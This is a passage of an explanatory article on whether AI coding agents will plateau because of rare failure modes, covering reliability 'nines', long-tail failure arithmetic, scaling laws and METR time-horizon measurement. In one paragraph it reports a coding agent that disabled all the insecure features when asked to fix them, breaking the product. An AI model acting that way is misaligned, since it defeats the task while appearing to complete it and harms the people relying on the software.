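# Will AI programming tools plateau because rare failures resist fixing?

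## What does it mean to say that AI programming tools will plateau?

AI programming tools write and change software. Early tools completed a line or a function as the programmer typed. Current tools, called coding agents, take on whole jobs, such as fixing a reported bug or building a new feature from a description, and they now finish many tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also fail, sometimes in ways nobody would have predicted. A plateau would be a lasting stop or sharp slowdown in the improvement of these tools. One argument for expecting a plateau is that many kinds of failure remain, each of which is rare and takes a lot of work to fix.

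### Coding agents and how testers score them

A coding agent is built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot open a file by itself. The harness, meaning the software around the model, supplies its tools, memory, permissions and checks, and runs it in a loop. If a user asks for a bug fix, the harness passes the model the request and a list of tools. The model's output names a file to read, and the harness reads it and adds the contents to the model's next input. The model then produces an edit, and the harness applies it, runs the program's tests and passes any error messages back to the model. This continues until the model's output marks the job as done or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost. *Components of A Coding Agent* likens the model to an engine and the agent to a control loop around it. *Harness engineering for coding agent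 users* (2026) gives the formula "Agent = Model + Harness".

The model and the software around it can each improve, and each can cause failures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a technical review, finds that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system, and that a gain measured in one layer often doesn't improve finished tasks. If the models stopped improving, the tools would therefore not necessarily plateau.

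*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the usual way to measure success. A tester gives the agent a set of tasks, lets it attempt each one several times, and uses a grader to accept or reject each result. The success rate is the share of attempts that pass. For code, the grader is mostly a set of automatic tests. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, takes real bug reports from public Python projects. A repair passes only if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the others still do.

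A model's output varies from run to run, and that single number doesn't show how consistently an agent solves each task. An erratic agent that fails every task one time in ten scores 90%, and so does a patchy agent that always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth. If testers run every task ten times and count only the tasks with ten successes, the erratic agent drops to about 35%, while the patchy one stays at 90%. This stricter measure is called pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Another measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. A programmer who can throw away bad attempts may care mostly about pass@k, but a company that puts an agent in front of its customers needs a high pass^k. More broadly, the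 company needs reliability, which means acceptable results across repeated runs and changed conditions.

### Nines and the long tail

Raising a tool's success rate by nine points, from 90% to 99%, cuts its failures tenfold. Out of 1,000 jobs, 100 fail at 90%, 10 at 99% and one at 99.9%. Engineers count this in nines, where each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate. A failure rate $f$ corresponds to $-\log_{10} f$ nines, so 95% success is about 1.3 nines. Codemanship's *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, a blog post by a software practitioner, describes the classic mistake as seeing a technology reach 90% and assuming that the last tenth will take a tenth of the time and money already spent.

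The failures counted in such a percentage have different causes. A failure mode is one way of going wrong, with its own cause and frequency. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) relayed an example from a team that had asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to apply the fixes from a security review. Afterwards nothing in the product worked, because the agent had switched off all the insecure features rather than repairing them, and had left a note to turn them on again later.

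The long tail is a large number of such oddities, each rare, that together can make up a sizeable share of the total. A hypothetical agent fails on 10% of its tasks. Five common failure modes account for one percentage point each, and 500 rare ones account for a hundredth of a point each. Fixing the five common ones raises the success rate to 95%. Reaching 99% then requires fixing 400 of the rare ones, and each fix adds only a hundredth as much as fixing a common one did. This example illustrates the pessimists' argument, which assumes that somebody has to find and fix the rare failures one at a time. A better model might remove hundreds of them at once.

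### Karpathy's march of nines

The worry got its name in October 2025 from *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla for five years, called progress there a "march of nines". "Every single nine is a constant amount of work," he said, and a demo that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. The gap between demo and product is widest where failures do the most harm. He included production software in that category, because one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people, but excluded "vibe coding", casual programming where little depends on the result.

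This is a rule of thumb from an experienced engineer, and he offered no measurements for it. He was not sure whether his own team had got through two nines or three. Codemanship's post makes much the same claim from experience with high-integrity software, again without data.

Constant work per nine does not by itself imply a plateau. If each nine takes work $W$, the failure rate after total work $E$ is $10^{-E/W}$, so it falls exponentially as work accumulates. How long a nine takes depends on how fast the work gets done. A laboratory that gains one nine this year and doubles its effort next year should gain two. Progress slows only if the work per nine grows or the amount of work done each year falls.

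Karpathy did not predict that progress would stop either. He called the problems tractable and expected about a decade of steady work, partly because each added nine of reliability takes effort and partly because agents then lacked whole abilities, such as learning on the job. His estimate was also for an unusually demanding kind of agent. As Willison (2025) noticed at the time, Karpathy had in mind something like an employee or an intern, which is much more than a model running tools in a loop.

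### Three claims under one word

People who say that coding agents will plateau may mean that the agents' abilities will stop growing, that the agents will become reliable slowly, or that users will always have to check the agents' work. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others.

The simplest version is a capability plateau, in which measured ability stops rising. Showing this would require flat scores over several generations of models, on tests where higher scores are still possible, whatever harness the testers use. A clear rise on a hard test would refute the claim for that period. So would continued growth in the time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent is predicted to finish at a stated success rate. This version is the easiest to check, and it is false for the recent past. Anthropic reports that models' scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40%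 to above 80% in a single year.

Under the slow-nines claim, ability keeps rising, but each further nine takes at least as long as the one before. On a fixed set of tasks, for example, going from 99% to 99.9% should take at least as long as going from 90% to 99%. The claim is false if these steps get shorter, and progress slows only if they get longer. If they take equal time, the claim is true but the tools have not strictly plateaued, though it may well feel that way to someone watching the average score, which rises by 9 points, then 0.9, then 0.09.

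Testing this claim takes many runs. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, and few benchmarks come near that. The available evidence covers lower levels of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that gains in reliability lag noticeably behind gains in capability. That lag is consistent with slow progress in reliability, but also with progress that starts late and then speeds up.

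A plateau can also mean that use stalls while the tools keep improving. People still have to check the tools' output, and that checking limits what they do with them. *It's time to be right*, the text of a talk by an engineer at Amazon Web Services, hypothesizes that defect rate will limit the opportunity for agents more than capability will. The talk sorts defects by frequency and seriousness. Many people will tolerate frequent defects if they are harmless, as in a throwaway script. When defects are rare but serious, only experts can use the agent, because somebody has to review and debug the output, and debugging code often takes more understanding than writing it. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described leading agents as unreliable enough to hamper deployment in many contexts.

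Checking is harder to give up on long jobs. If each step of a job succeeds independently with probability $p$, and a person wants all the steps between two checks to succeed with probability $R$, *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) calculates that the person has to check every $\log R / \log p$ steps, rounded down. At 99% per step and a target of 90%, that is every 10 steps. The paper concludes that the need for checks shrinks only slowly as agents get better, but its formula implies a faster decline. At 99.9% per step the interval is 105 steps, so each additional nine of reliability makes it about ten times longer. The number of checks per job stays the same only if people hand over jobs that lengthen at the same rate.

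If use stalls, the hours of human review per unit of finished software will stop falling, and companies will keep agents away from work where errors are expensive. A growing volume of consequential software that ships without human review, and breaks no more often than reviewed software, would refute the claim that use has stalled. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a possible example, a workflow with heavy testing and no human review that produced much higher quality than any review-reliant workflow its author knew of. This is one person's experience, and the author admits to a bias from a decade at a company with a strong testing culture. But it shows that "unchecked" could mean either without human review or without any verifier. A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects an agent's work, such as a test suite, a proof checker, another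 model or a human reviewer. Agents may always need a verifier, but it may not always have to be a person.

### When the test runs out

Scores can also flatten because models already solve nearly all of a test's tasks. Such a test is called saturated, and it no longer separates better models from worse ones. Some tasks are usually broken, with vague instructions or a faulty grader, so the highest possible score is below 100%. Near that maximum, a large improvement in the model raises the score very little. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code-review company that was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Its tests were short, single-attempt coding problems, which missed the model's gains on longer work. Qodo then built new tests that showed the progress.

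A faulty test can make a model seem to have reached its limit well before the test is saturated. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, another benchmark. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. The same model scored 95% after the faults were fixed and it ran in a less restrictive harness. Most of the shortfall in the first score therefore came from the benchmark's faults and the harness, not from the model's limits.

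### What the tools do in December 2026

Coding agents now produce most of the new code at some of the companies that build them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, says Claude made over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Infobae adds that the filing does not define a "contribution" or state how much of the code goes into use without human edits. The share is also a poor gauge of recent progress, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, already gave a figure of 90% in October 2025, according to Mint's *90% of code at Anthropic now written by AI*. Google's figure in spring 2026 was 75%, up from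 25% in October 2024, and Microsoft's was between 20% and 30%, though Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI*, warns that companies count different things. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. In August about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time, and Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, but did no part of it fully autonomously.

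## Why might rare failures resist fixing?

Developers usually learn about a failure mode when it ruins someone's task. One that occurs once in 100 tasks shows up almost immediately, but one that occurs once in a million can go unnoticed through years of testing. How much this slows developers down depends on how common each failure mode is and how many each fix removes.

### The residual failure rate

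Suppose that mode $i$ spoils a fraction $p_i$ of tasks, that no task fails for two reasons at once, and that developers permanently fix each mode the first time they see it. A mode survives $n$ tasks only if none of them triggers it, which has probability $(1-p_i)^n$. If it survives, it spoils the next task with probability $p_i$. Adding up all the modes gives the expected failure rate after $n$ tasks:

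$$F(n) = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^n$$

Two imaginary agents start with a failure rate of 5%. The short-tailed agent has 50 failure modes, each of which occurs once per 1,000 tasks. The long-tailed agent has five groups of failure modes, and each group accounts for one percentage point of the failure rate. The first group is a single mode that occurs once per 100 tasks. The other four groups are 10 modes that each occur once per 1,000 tasks, 100 that each occur once per 10,000, 1,000 that each occur once per 100,000, and 10,000 that each occur once per million.

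| Tasks so far | Short-tailed agent fails on | Long-tailed agent fails on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.0002% | 2.3% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 1.3% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 0.4% |
| 10,000,000 | practically 0 | 0.00005% |

After 1,000 tasks, each of the short-tailed agent's failure modes has a 37% chance of having escaped notice, so its expected failure rate is about 1.8%, or 37% of the original 5%. After 10,000 tasks, each mode's chance of having escaped notice is about 1 in 22,000. The long-tailed agent's failure rate falls by only about one percentage point with each tenfold increase in experience, because each increase eliminates roughly one group of failure modes. Each point also takes more work. Its developers make about 230 fixes to gain one point between 1,000 and 10,000 tasks, and about 1,430 to gain the next between 10,000 and 100,000.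 This progress looks a lot like a plateau, even though every fix works perfectly.

This agent has no failure modes rarer than one in a million, so ten million tasks are enough to remove practically all of them. A tool with a million users reaches that total after ten tasks per user. For the slowdown to last, the tail of rare failures must extend beyond what users' tasks can expose, or developers must miss most of the failures.

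### Faults in ordinary software

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published an analysis of faults in the company's software, treating each as a source of random failures with its own rate. Most of the faults would surface only once in thousands of years of use. A fairly small number of high-rate faults, which were found early, caused most of the problems. Adams concluded that once a program had seen some hundreds of months of use, a typical customer was better off installing the fix for a newly found fault only after the fault caused trouble, because fixes can introduce new errors.

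IBM's software therefore had a long tail of rare faults, but users hardly ever encountered most of them, so the tail accounted for few of the failures. The pessimistic argument about coding agents depends on a heavy tail, in which the rare failure modes still add up to a failure rate high enough to matter.

Reliability-growth models forecast how much more reliable a system will become as engineers test it. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes their use in American defence procurement. Some early models gave every remaining fault the same failure rate. The British researcher Bev Littlewood let the rates differ, so that early repairs help more than later ones because they tend to fix the faults that cause failures most often.

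A worst-case limit comes from Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*. A fault with failure rate $\lambda$ is still present after usage time $t$ with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, so its expected contribution to the failure rate is $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$. If the fault is frequent, somebody has probably found it by then, and if it is very rare it hardly matters. The contribution is largest when $\lambda = 1/t$, where it equals $1/(et)$, with $e \approx 2.718$. A program that started with $N$ faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most

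$$\lambda_t \le \frac{N}{et}$$

After 1,000 tasks, the short-tailed agent's failure rate equals this limit, because all 50 of its modes have the frequency that gives the highest failure rate at that point. For the long-tailed agent, with its 11,111 modes, the limit is useless until about 4,000 tasks because it exceeds 100%. After a million tasks, the limit is 0.41%, close to the true rate of 0.37%.

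If the number of faults, $N$, is finite, the upper limit on the failure rate keeps falling as use accumulates. Bishop and Bloomfield point out that repair leaves the failure rate unchanged only in the extreme case of infinitely many, infinitely rare faults. They also mention that Littlewood and Strigini had observed software for which testing became less and less productive, with the ratio of testing time to time between failures rising steadily. Under Bishop and Bloomfield's assumptions, that ratio can never exceed $N/e$, so it must eventually stop rising, though this may take a very long time if $N$ is large.

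A long tail doesn't have to mean slow progress. Bishop and Bloomfield analyze a case where every tenfold range of failure rates contains the same number of faults. The overall failure rate then falls in proportion to $1/t$, so each tenfold increase in use adds a full nine of reliability. The long-tailed agent does much worse because it has ten times as many failure modes at each tenfold step down in frequency. Progress therefore depends mainly on how quickly failure modes multiply as they get rarer, which would be very hard to measure for a coding agent.

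Real programs have mostly been at least as reliable as the limit predicts. In one experiment with 31 known faults, most of the times to failure were longer than the theoretical minimum, and the one that fell far short was caused by a faulty repair. In a telephone exchange called Tropico-R, failures fell from about one a day to about one a year as engineers found and repaired faults, an improvement of more than two nines. Given the initial failure rate, a refined version of the model predicted this decline to within a factor of three. The exchange became less reliable for a while when engineers installed it at new sites, probably because new configurations and habits of use triggered previously unseen faults.

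The theory assumes that usage stays stable, that developers correct every fault as soon as it causes a failure, and that repairs leave the other faults unchanged. Mass-produced industrial software comes fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but coding agents don't, because people give them new kinds of work as they improve, many bad edits go unnoticed, and retraining a model can change its behaviour on every task.

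### When one repair removes many failures

That last difference can help the developers. The formula for $F(n)$ assumes that each failure mode needs its own fix, but many modes may share a cause. Suppose that the modes in each of the long-tailed agent's three rarest groups stem from ten causes. In the group of 10,000 modes that each occur once per million tasks, each cause then accounts for 1,000 modes, so it produces a failure once per 1,000 tasks. The same is true of the causes in the other two groups. If developers fix these causes and not only the individual failures, the long-tailed agent's failure rate drops almost to zero after 10,000 tasks, just like the short-tailed agent's.

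An agent might, for example, edit functions without checking for code that depends on them. This one habit would break thousands of programs in different ways, and each failure would look like an isolated oddity to the person who encountered it. Training the agent to check would prevent most of these failures, including many that had not yet happened. Skills can also build on one another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which broad training supplied the prerequisites for a narrow skill, and in which models learned component tasks before the tasks composed of them. A rare skill made up mostly of common parts may therefore need few examples of its own.

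Isolated facts are at the other extreme. A model can't infer an undocumented quirk of an obscure library from anything else in its training data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Kandpal and colleagues that accuracy on rare facts rises with the logarithm of model size, a relationship that fits very closely within one family of models. Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds about the same number of points. The long-tailed agent improves with experience in the same way. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) also describes failures on rare and specialised knowledge that persist while average performance improves.

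But a model doesn't need to remember a fact that it can look up. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites a finding that models reliably remember only popular subjects and need retrieval for less common ones, meaning the system fetches relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. A coding agent can also read a library's source code or run a small test to see how the library behaves. This helps only when the agent looks, but failing to look is a habit that training can change across many situations at once.

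### Scaling laws from a long tail of skills

Much of the improvement in language models comes from larger models and more training data, without anyone fixing particular failures. Developers measure this improvement by the loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Loss falls along a power law. Each time developers multiply the amount of data by a given factor, the part of the loss above a fixed floor shrinks by a constant factor. One family of theories explains this pattern by supposing that there is a long tail of things to learn, many of them rare.

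Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed a very simple learner that memorises labelled items. It answers correctly if it has seen an item before and makes an error if the item is new. Its expected error after $n$ examples is exactly the formula for $F(n)$, with items in place of failure modes. If there are $m$ equally common items, the error falls exponentially, roughly as $e^{-n/m}$. The result is different if the items follow a Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the $i$-th most common item is proportional to $i^{-(\alpha+1)}$ for some $\alpha > 0$. The error then falls as a power law:

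$$F(n) \propto n^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the exponent $\beta$ is one half, and a tenfold cut in errors takes 100 times as many examples. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it takes a hundred billion times as many. Small differences in how heavy the tail is therefore determine whether another tenfold cut is difficult or practically impossible. Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" for deep learning, mainly because a learner that only memorises can't generalise from one item to another. He also tested the model on the words of a book, where more than half of the distinct words appeared only once. The power law fitted reasonably well at first, but the error eventually fell faster because the book has a finite vocabulary.

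Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, moved the idea from memorised items to skills. They conjectured that predicting text requires a great many separate pieces of knowledge or ability, which they named quanta, that a model has either learned a quantum or not, and that models learn the most frequently useful ones first. If the $k$-th quantum matters for a fraction of tokens proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, a model that has learned the first $n$ still does badly wherever it needs one of the others, and its excess loss is

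$$L_n - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), the excess loss falls as a power of model size, with exponent $\alpha$. If a model has to see a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, the excess loss falls as a power of the amount of data, with exponent $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, the same exponent as Hutter's.

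Michaud and colleagues first tested this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks of very different frequencies. Small neural networks learned each subtask rather suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. The pattern was less clear in real language models. As models grew, their predictions of some tokens improved suddenly at one size, but predictions of most tokens improved at several sizes, which would mean that predicting them depends on several quanta.

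If the theory is right, a larger training run fixes many rare failures at once, without anyone having to find them first. The smooth curve would then be the sum of a huge number of small, sudden fixes.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. The researchers tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 110 training runs on real text, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. A token's loss typically stayed high for a while, dropped within a fairly short stretch of training, and then levelled off. The times of these drops had a heavy-tailed distribution, close to a power law. That distribution and one standard shape for the drop were enough to reconstruct how fast the overall loss fell. When the researchers gave more weight to training samples whose tokens were about to become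 learnable, the loss fell 11% faster. Their method fits a single main drop to each token, so it can't show whether a token depends on one skill or several. Still, the results are good evidence that text contains a long tail of things for models to learn, and that developers have some control over how fast models learn them.

However, a power law in the loss doesn't prove that the data has a long tail. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small models to predict random walks on a random network of about 8,000 points. The loss followed a power law even though neither the network nor the walks contain one. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation, in which more data mainly lets a model use words further back in the text. They measured how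 quickly the correlation between words fades with distance and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next word. They predicted the exponent relating loss to the amount of data from these two measurements alone, and the prediction matched training runs on children's stories and Wikipedia articles.

The quanta theory also seems too pessimistic about training time. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory accurately predicts the effect of model size but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. It assumes that a skill half as common takes twice as long to learn, which makes sense only for the simplest training method.

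These studies all concern text prediction or toy problems. A power law for loss makes a power law for failed tasks plausible but doesn't guarantee it, because a coding agent can predict nearly every token of a program well and still delete the wrong file.

### Diminishing returns without a ceiling

If the failure rate is $f = A x^{-\beta}$, where $x$ is the total input of data or computing power and $A$ is a constant, the number of nines is

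$$-\log_{10} f = \beta \log_{10} x - \log_{10} A$$

Each further nine of reliability multiplies the required input by $10^{1/\beta}$, so with $\beta = 0.5$, every nine needs 100 times as much input as the one before it. Karpathy's version is milder, since each nine takes the same amount of work. But the curve does not stop at any level of reliability.

How quickly users see improvement then depends on how fast the input grows. If it grows tenfold every three years and $\beta$ is 0.5, the tools gain a nine every six years for as long as the growth lasts. If $\beta$ is 0.1, each nine takes 30 years. Progress is also slow if a laboratory adds the same amount of input every year. With $\beta = 0.5$, tools that reached 99% after two years would reach 99.9% after 200, which would be a plateau in practice even though there is no hard limit on reliability.

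A practitioner's blog post, tianpan.co's *The 90% Reliability Wall*, calls 90% a natural stopping point, partly because going from 90% to 95% reportedly takes about 20 times the resources. That figure is second-hand and comes from deep learning in general. The step halves the failures, so the figure, taken at face value, corresponds to $\beta \approx 0.23$. That is a steep increase in resources, but the next halving would take the same increase, so 90% isn't special, which popular accounts of a "wall" tend to overlook.

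The exponents measured for loss differ too much to settle the question. Michaud and colleagues found an exponent of 0.083 for average loss against model size. At that rate, cutting loss tenfold would take a model about a trillion times larger. Barkeshli and colleagues found about 0.5 for loss against the amount of data in small language models, after subtracting the loss that no model could remove. They warn that skipping this subtraction can make an exponent look less than half its true size. To predict how fast failures will fall, a researcher therefore first needs to know how many can't be removed.

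Learning rarer skills also requires new training data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the quanta theory to models that train on the same text several times, and assumes that repetition adds no new rare skills. Under that assumption, both the size of the model and the amount of distinct data limit how rare a skill it can learn. Coding agents produce new data whenever they run a program and observe the result, which may ease the shortage if the rare situations occur in those runs.

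### What could produce a real ceiling

A ceiling on reliability means a floor under the failure rate. The formula becomes

$$f = f_\infty + A x^{-\beta}$$

where $f_\infty$ is the irreducible error, which remains however much input developers add, and the rest is reducible. For example, an agent might fail on 5% of tasks, one point of which is irreducible. With $\beta = 0.5$, a hundredfold increase in input brings its failure rate down to 1.4%, and another hundredfold increase brings it only to 1.04%.

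Missing information in the request is the clearest source of irreducible error. If a user asks for a date filter without saying whether to include the end date, and half of all users want it each way, an agent that has to guess will be wrong half the time however capable it is. The tianpan.co post suggests giving people the same inputs and treating the error as irreducible if they also fail or disagree. This is only a rough guide, because a model might do better than the people, and the people might all have missed something in the inputs. The irreducible error rate is also lower for an agent that can ask the user or read the project's earlier discussions than for one that has to answer straight away.

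Wrong labels, meaning training examples or tests with the wrong answer marked as correct, do more damage when they are consistent than when they are random. Hutter extended his model to labels that contain random noise. A learner can cope with this noise by going with the majority. The measured loss never reaches zero, because the labels themselves remain unpredictable, but the rest of the error still follows the same scaling law. If a test suite always accepts programs that mishandle leap years, however, training rewards the mistake every time, and more of the same training reinforces it.

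The training signal from rare cases can also be too weak, as *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) shows. In the paper's simplified setting, the value of a feature (something the model can represent internally) is its importance within a task multiplied by the task's frequency. A model with room for $N$ features ends up with the $N$ most valuable, so it may never learn the features of a rare task. Training for up to ten times as long made no difference. When the researchers withheld a rare task for long stretches and then reintroduced it, small models learned it briefly and lost it again as common tasks overwrote it, while larger models kept what they had learned and built on it. The researchers then added new tasks to the training of real language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and only the larger ones learned the rare and complex tasks.

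Even unlimited data won't lift this ceiling for a model of a given size trained on a given mixture of data, but developers can get past it by building a larger model or by showing the model the rare task more often. They can show it the task more often only if they know about the task, and the original formula was too optimistic about this because it assumed that developers see every failure. If they notice only a fraction $q$ of failures, mode $i$ contributes $p_i(1-qp_i)^n$. With one failure in ten noticed, the short-tailed agent needs 10,000 tasks instead of 1,000 to get down to 1.8%. If half of its modes produce failures that nobody ever recognises, such as slightly wrong figures in a report, its failure rate always stays above 2.5%.

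Fixes that create new faults could in principle cancel all progress. If each repair introduces $r$ new faults on average, removing $N$ original faults takes $N/(1-r)$ repairs. That is twice as many at $r = 0.5$ and ten times as many at $r = 0.9$, and at $r = 1$ the work never ends. Bishop and Bloomfield find that an occasional bad repair matters little in the long run, because new faults are discovered by the same process as old ones. Retraining a model is riskier than editing a line of code because it can weaken skills that seem unrelated to the repair, as it did in Huang and colleagues' small models. Developers can guard against this by keeping a test for every failure they have fixed, but those tests catch only old failures. They will probably miss a new one that occurs once in 100,000 tasks, and developers then have to search for it from scratch.

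## How does success fall as tasks get longer?

So far the arithmetic has treated all tasks alike, but a longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. METR, a research non-profit, has done the most to measure this. It estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's chance of success drops to 50% or 80%. Those rates are too low for much serious work, where a user may need 99%. Agents can reach 99% only on far shorter tasks. Nobody knows how much shorter, because that depends on how success falls with task length at very high success rates, where there is hardly any data.

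### From human hours to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's method, which uses 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing custom code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. METR's current suite has 228 tasks, none longer than about 30 hours.

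METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average on which one very slow person has little effect. If METR has no usable times for a task, it relies on an expert's estimate. Each agent attempts every task about six to eight times, and an automatic grader passes or fails each attempt. The agent's speed isn't counted, and agents usually finish much faster than people, so a twelve-hour horizon refers to twelve hours of human work, not how long the agent works.

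Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results. If $t$ is the human time for a task, the agent's chance of success is

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}$$

At $t = h$ this equals one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The other number, $b$, sets how steeply success falls on either side of it. Statisticians call the curve log-logistic, because it has the S-shape of a logistic curve when the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of time. Solving for the length at which the agent succeeds at a rate $q$ gives

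$$t_q = h\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{1/b}$$

The 80% horizon is therefore $h/4^{1/b}$, which is a quarter of $h$ if $b$ is 1 and less than that if $b$ is smaller.

The gap was especially wide for Claude Opus 4.6, which in March 2026 had the longest 50% horizon of any model METR had measured. METR (2026) estimates that horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, after correcting a statistical mistake that had inflated the figures for recent models. The model's 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes, so a user who needs it to succeed 80% of the time rather than half the time has to give it tasks about a tenth as long.

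Neither figure is precise. In its announcement of the larger suite, METR (2026) says that only 31 of the tasks take eight hours or more and that it has timed people on just five of those. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR found no sign of cheating and attributed the drop to the influence of a few tasks. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

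Failures on easy tasks also distort the fitted curve. METR took the results for Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. Although this made the agent's record strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it can account for failures on easy tasks only by becoming flatter overall, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. Some of the gap between Opus 4.6's two horizons therefore comes from occasional failures on short tasks, not from difficulty with tasks of an hour or two.

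### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

The formula gives a 99% horizon for any agent, but METR doesn't publish one. To measure it directly, METR would need many tasks that agents almost always complete. Such tasks would have to be very short, which makes it hard to design them and to measure reliably how long people take to do them.

In a METR (2026) note on the limits of the method, Thomas Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, which is more than the whole current suite contains. Even then, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time would fail only about three of the 300. The tasks must be diverse because a set of similar ones could easily miss the rare situations that make the agent fail in real use.

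Faulty tasks would be an even bigger problem. If 2% of the tasks in every band were impossible or had a faulty grader, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, so every agent's estimated 99% horizon would be zero. According to Kwa's note, the share of faulty tasks therefore needs to be far below 1%.

METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons because those two have grown at similar rates. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as Kwa explains, both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement. Better results on very hard tasks can even lower the 80% horizon.

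### The half-life model

Without data at 99%, researchers can only extrapolate from the data they have, and it helps to have a reason for choosing a particular curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, took a curve from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. In the simplest case the hazard rate is constant, as it is for a radioactive atom, which is no more likely to decay in its thousandth year than in its first.

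An agent with a constant hazard rate has a half-life. If it gets through a stretch of work of length $h$ half the time, it gets through two such stretches a quarter of the time and three an eighth of the time. A task of length $t$ contains $t/h$ stretches, so

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Setting this equal to $q$ and taking logarithms gives the horizon at any success rate:

$$t_q = h\,\frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}$$

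The 80% horizon is then $0.32h$, the 90% horizon about $h/7$, and the 99% horizon $h/69$. Each additional nine of reliability shortens the horizon by a factor of about ten.

Ord explains such a pattern by treating a long task as a chain of smaller ones, in which the agent must succeed at every step and rarely recovers from a mistake. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to complete a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of getting each day's work right, it has only a 25% chance of getting both days right.

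The half-life curve fitted METR's early data about as well as the log-logistic curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% horizon, and the half-life model predicts about a third. The model is much less accurate for Opus 4.6, for which it predicts an 80% horizon of almost four hours. The idea that a mistake is usually fatal also fits newer models less well. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failed runs of an early GPT-4 agent and found that in 12 of them the agent had kept repeating an action that didn't work. The later o1 model did this in only two of its 32 failed runs. In half of the o1 failures, the agent gave up or submitted its answer too early.

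*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), by Sinha and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to steps instead of hours. The formula is the one that *The Novelty Bottleneck* uses for the interval between human checks, with a target of 50%. At an accuracy of $p$ per step, a model that can't repair its errors has an even chance of completing

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

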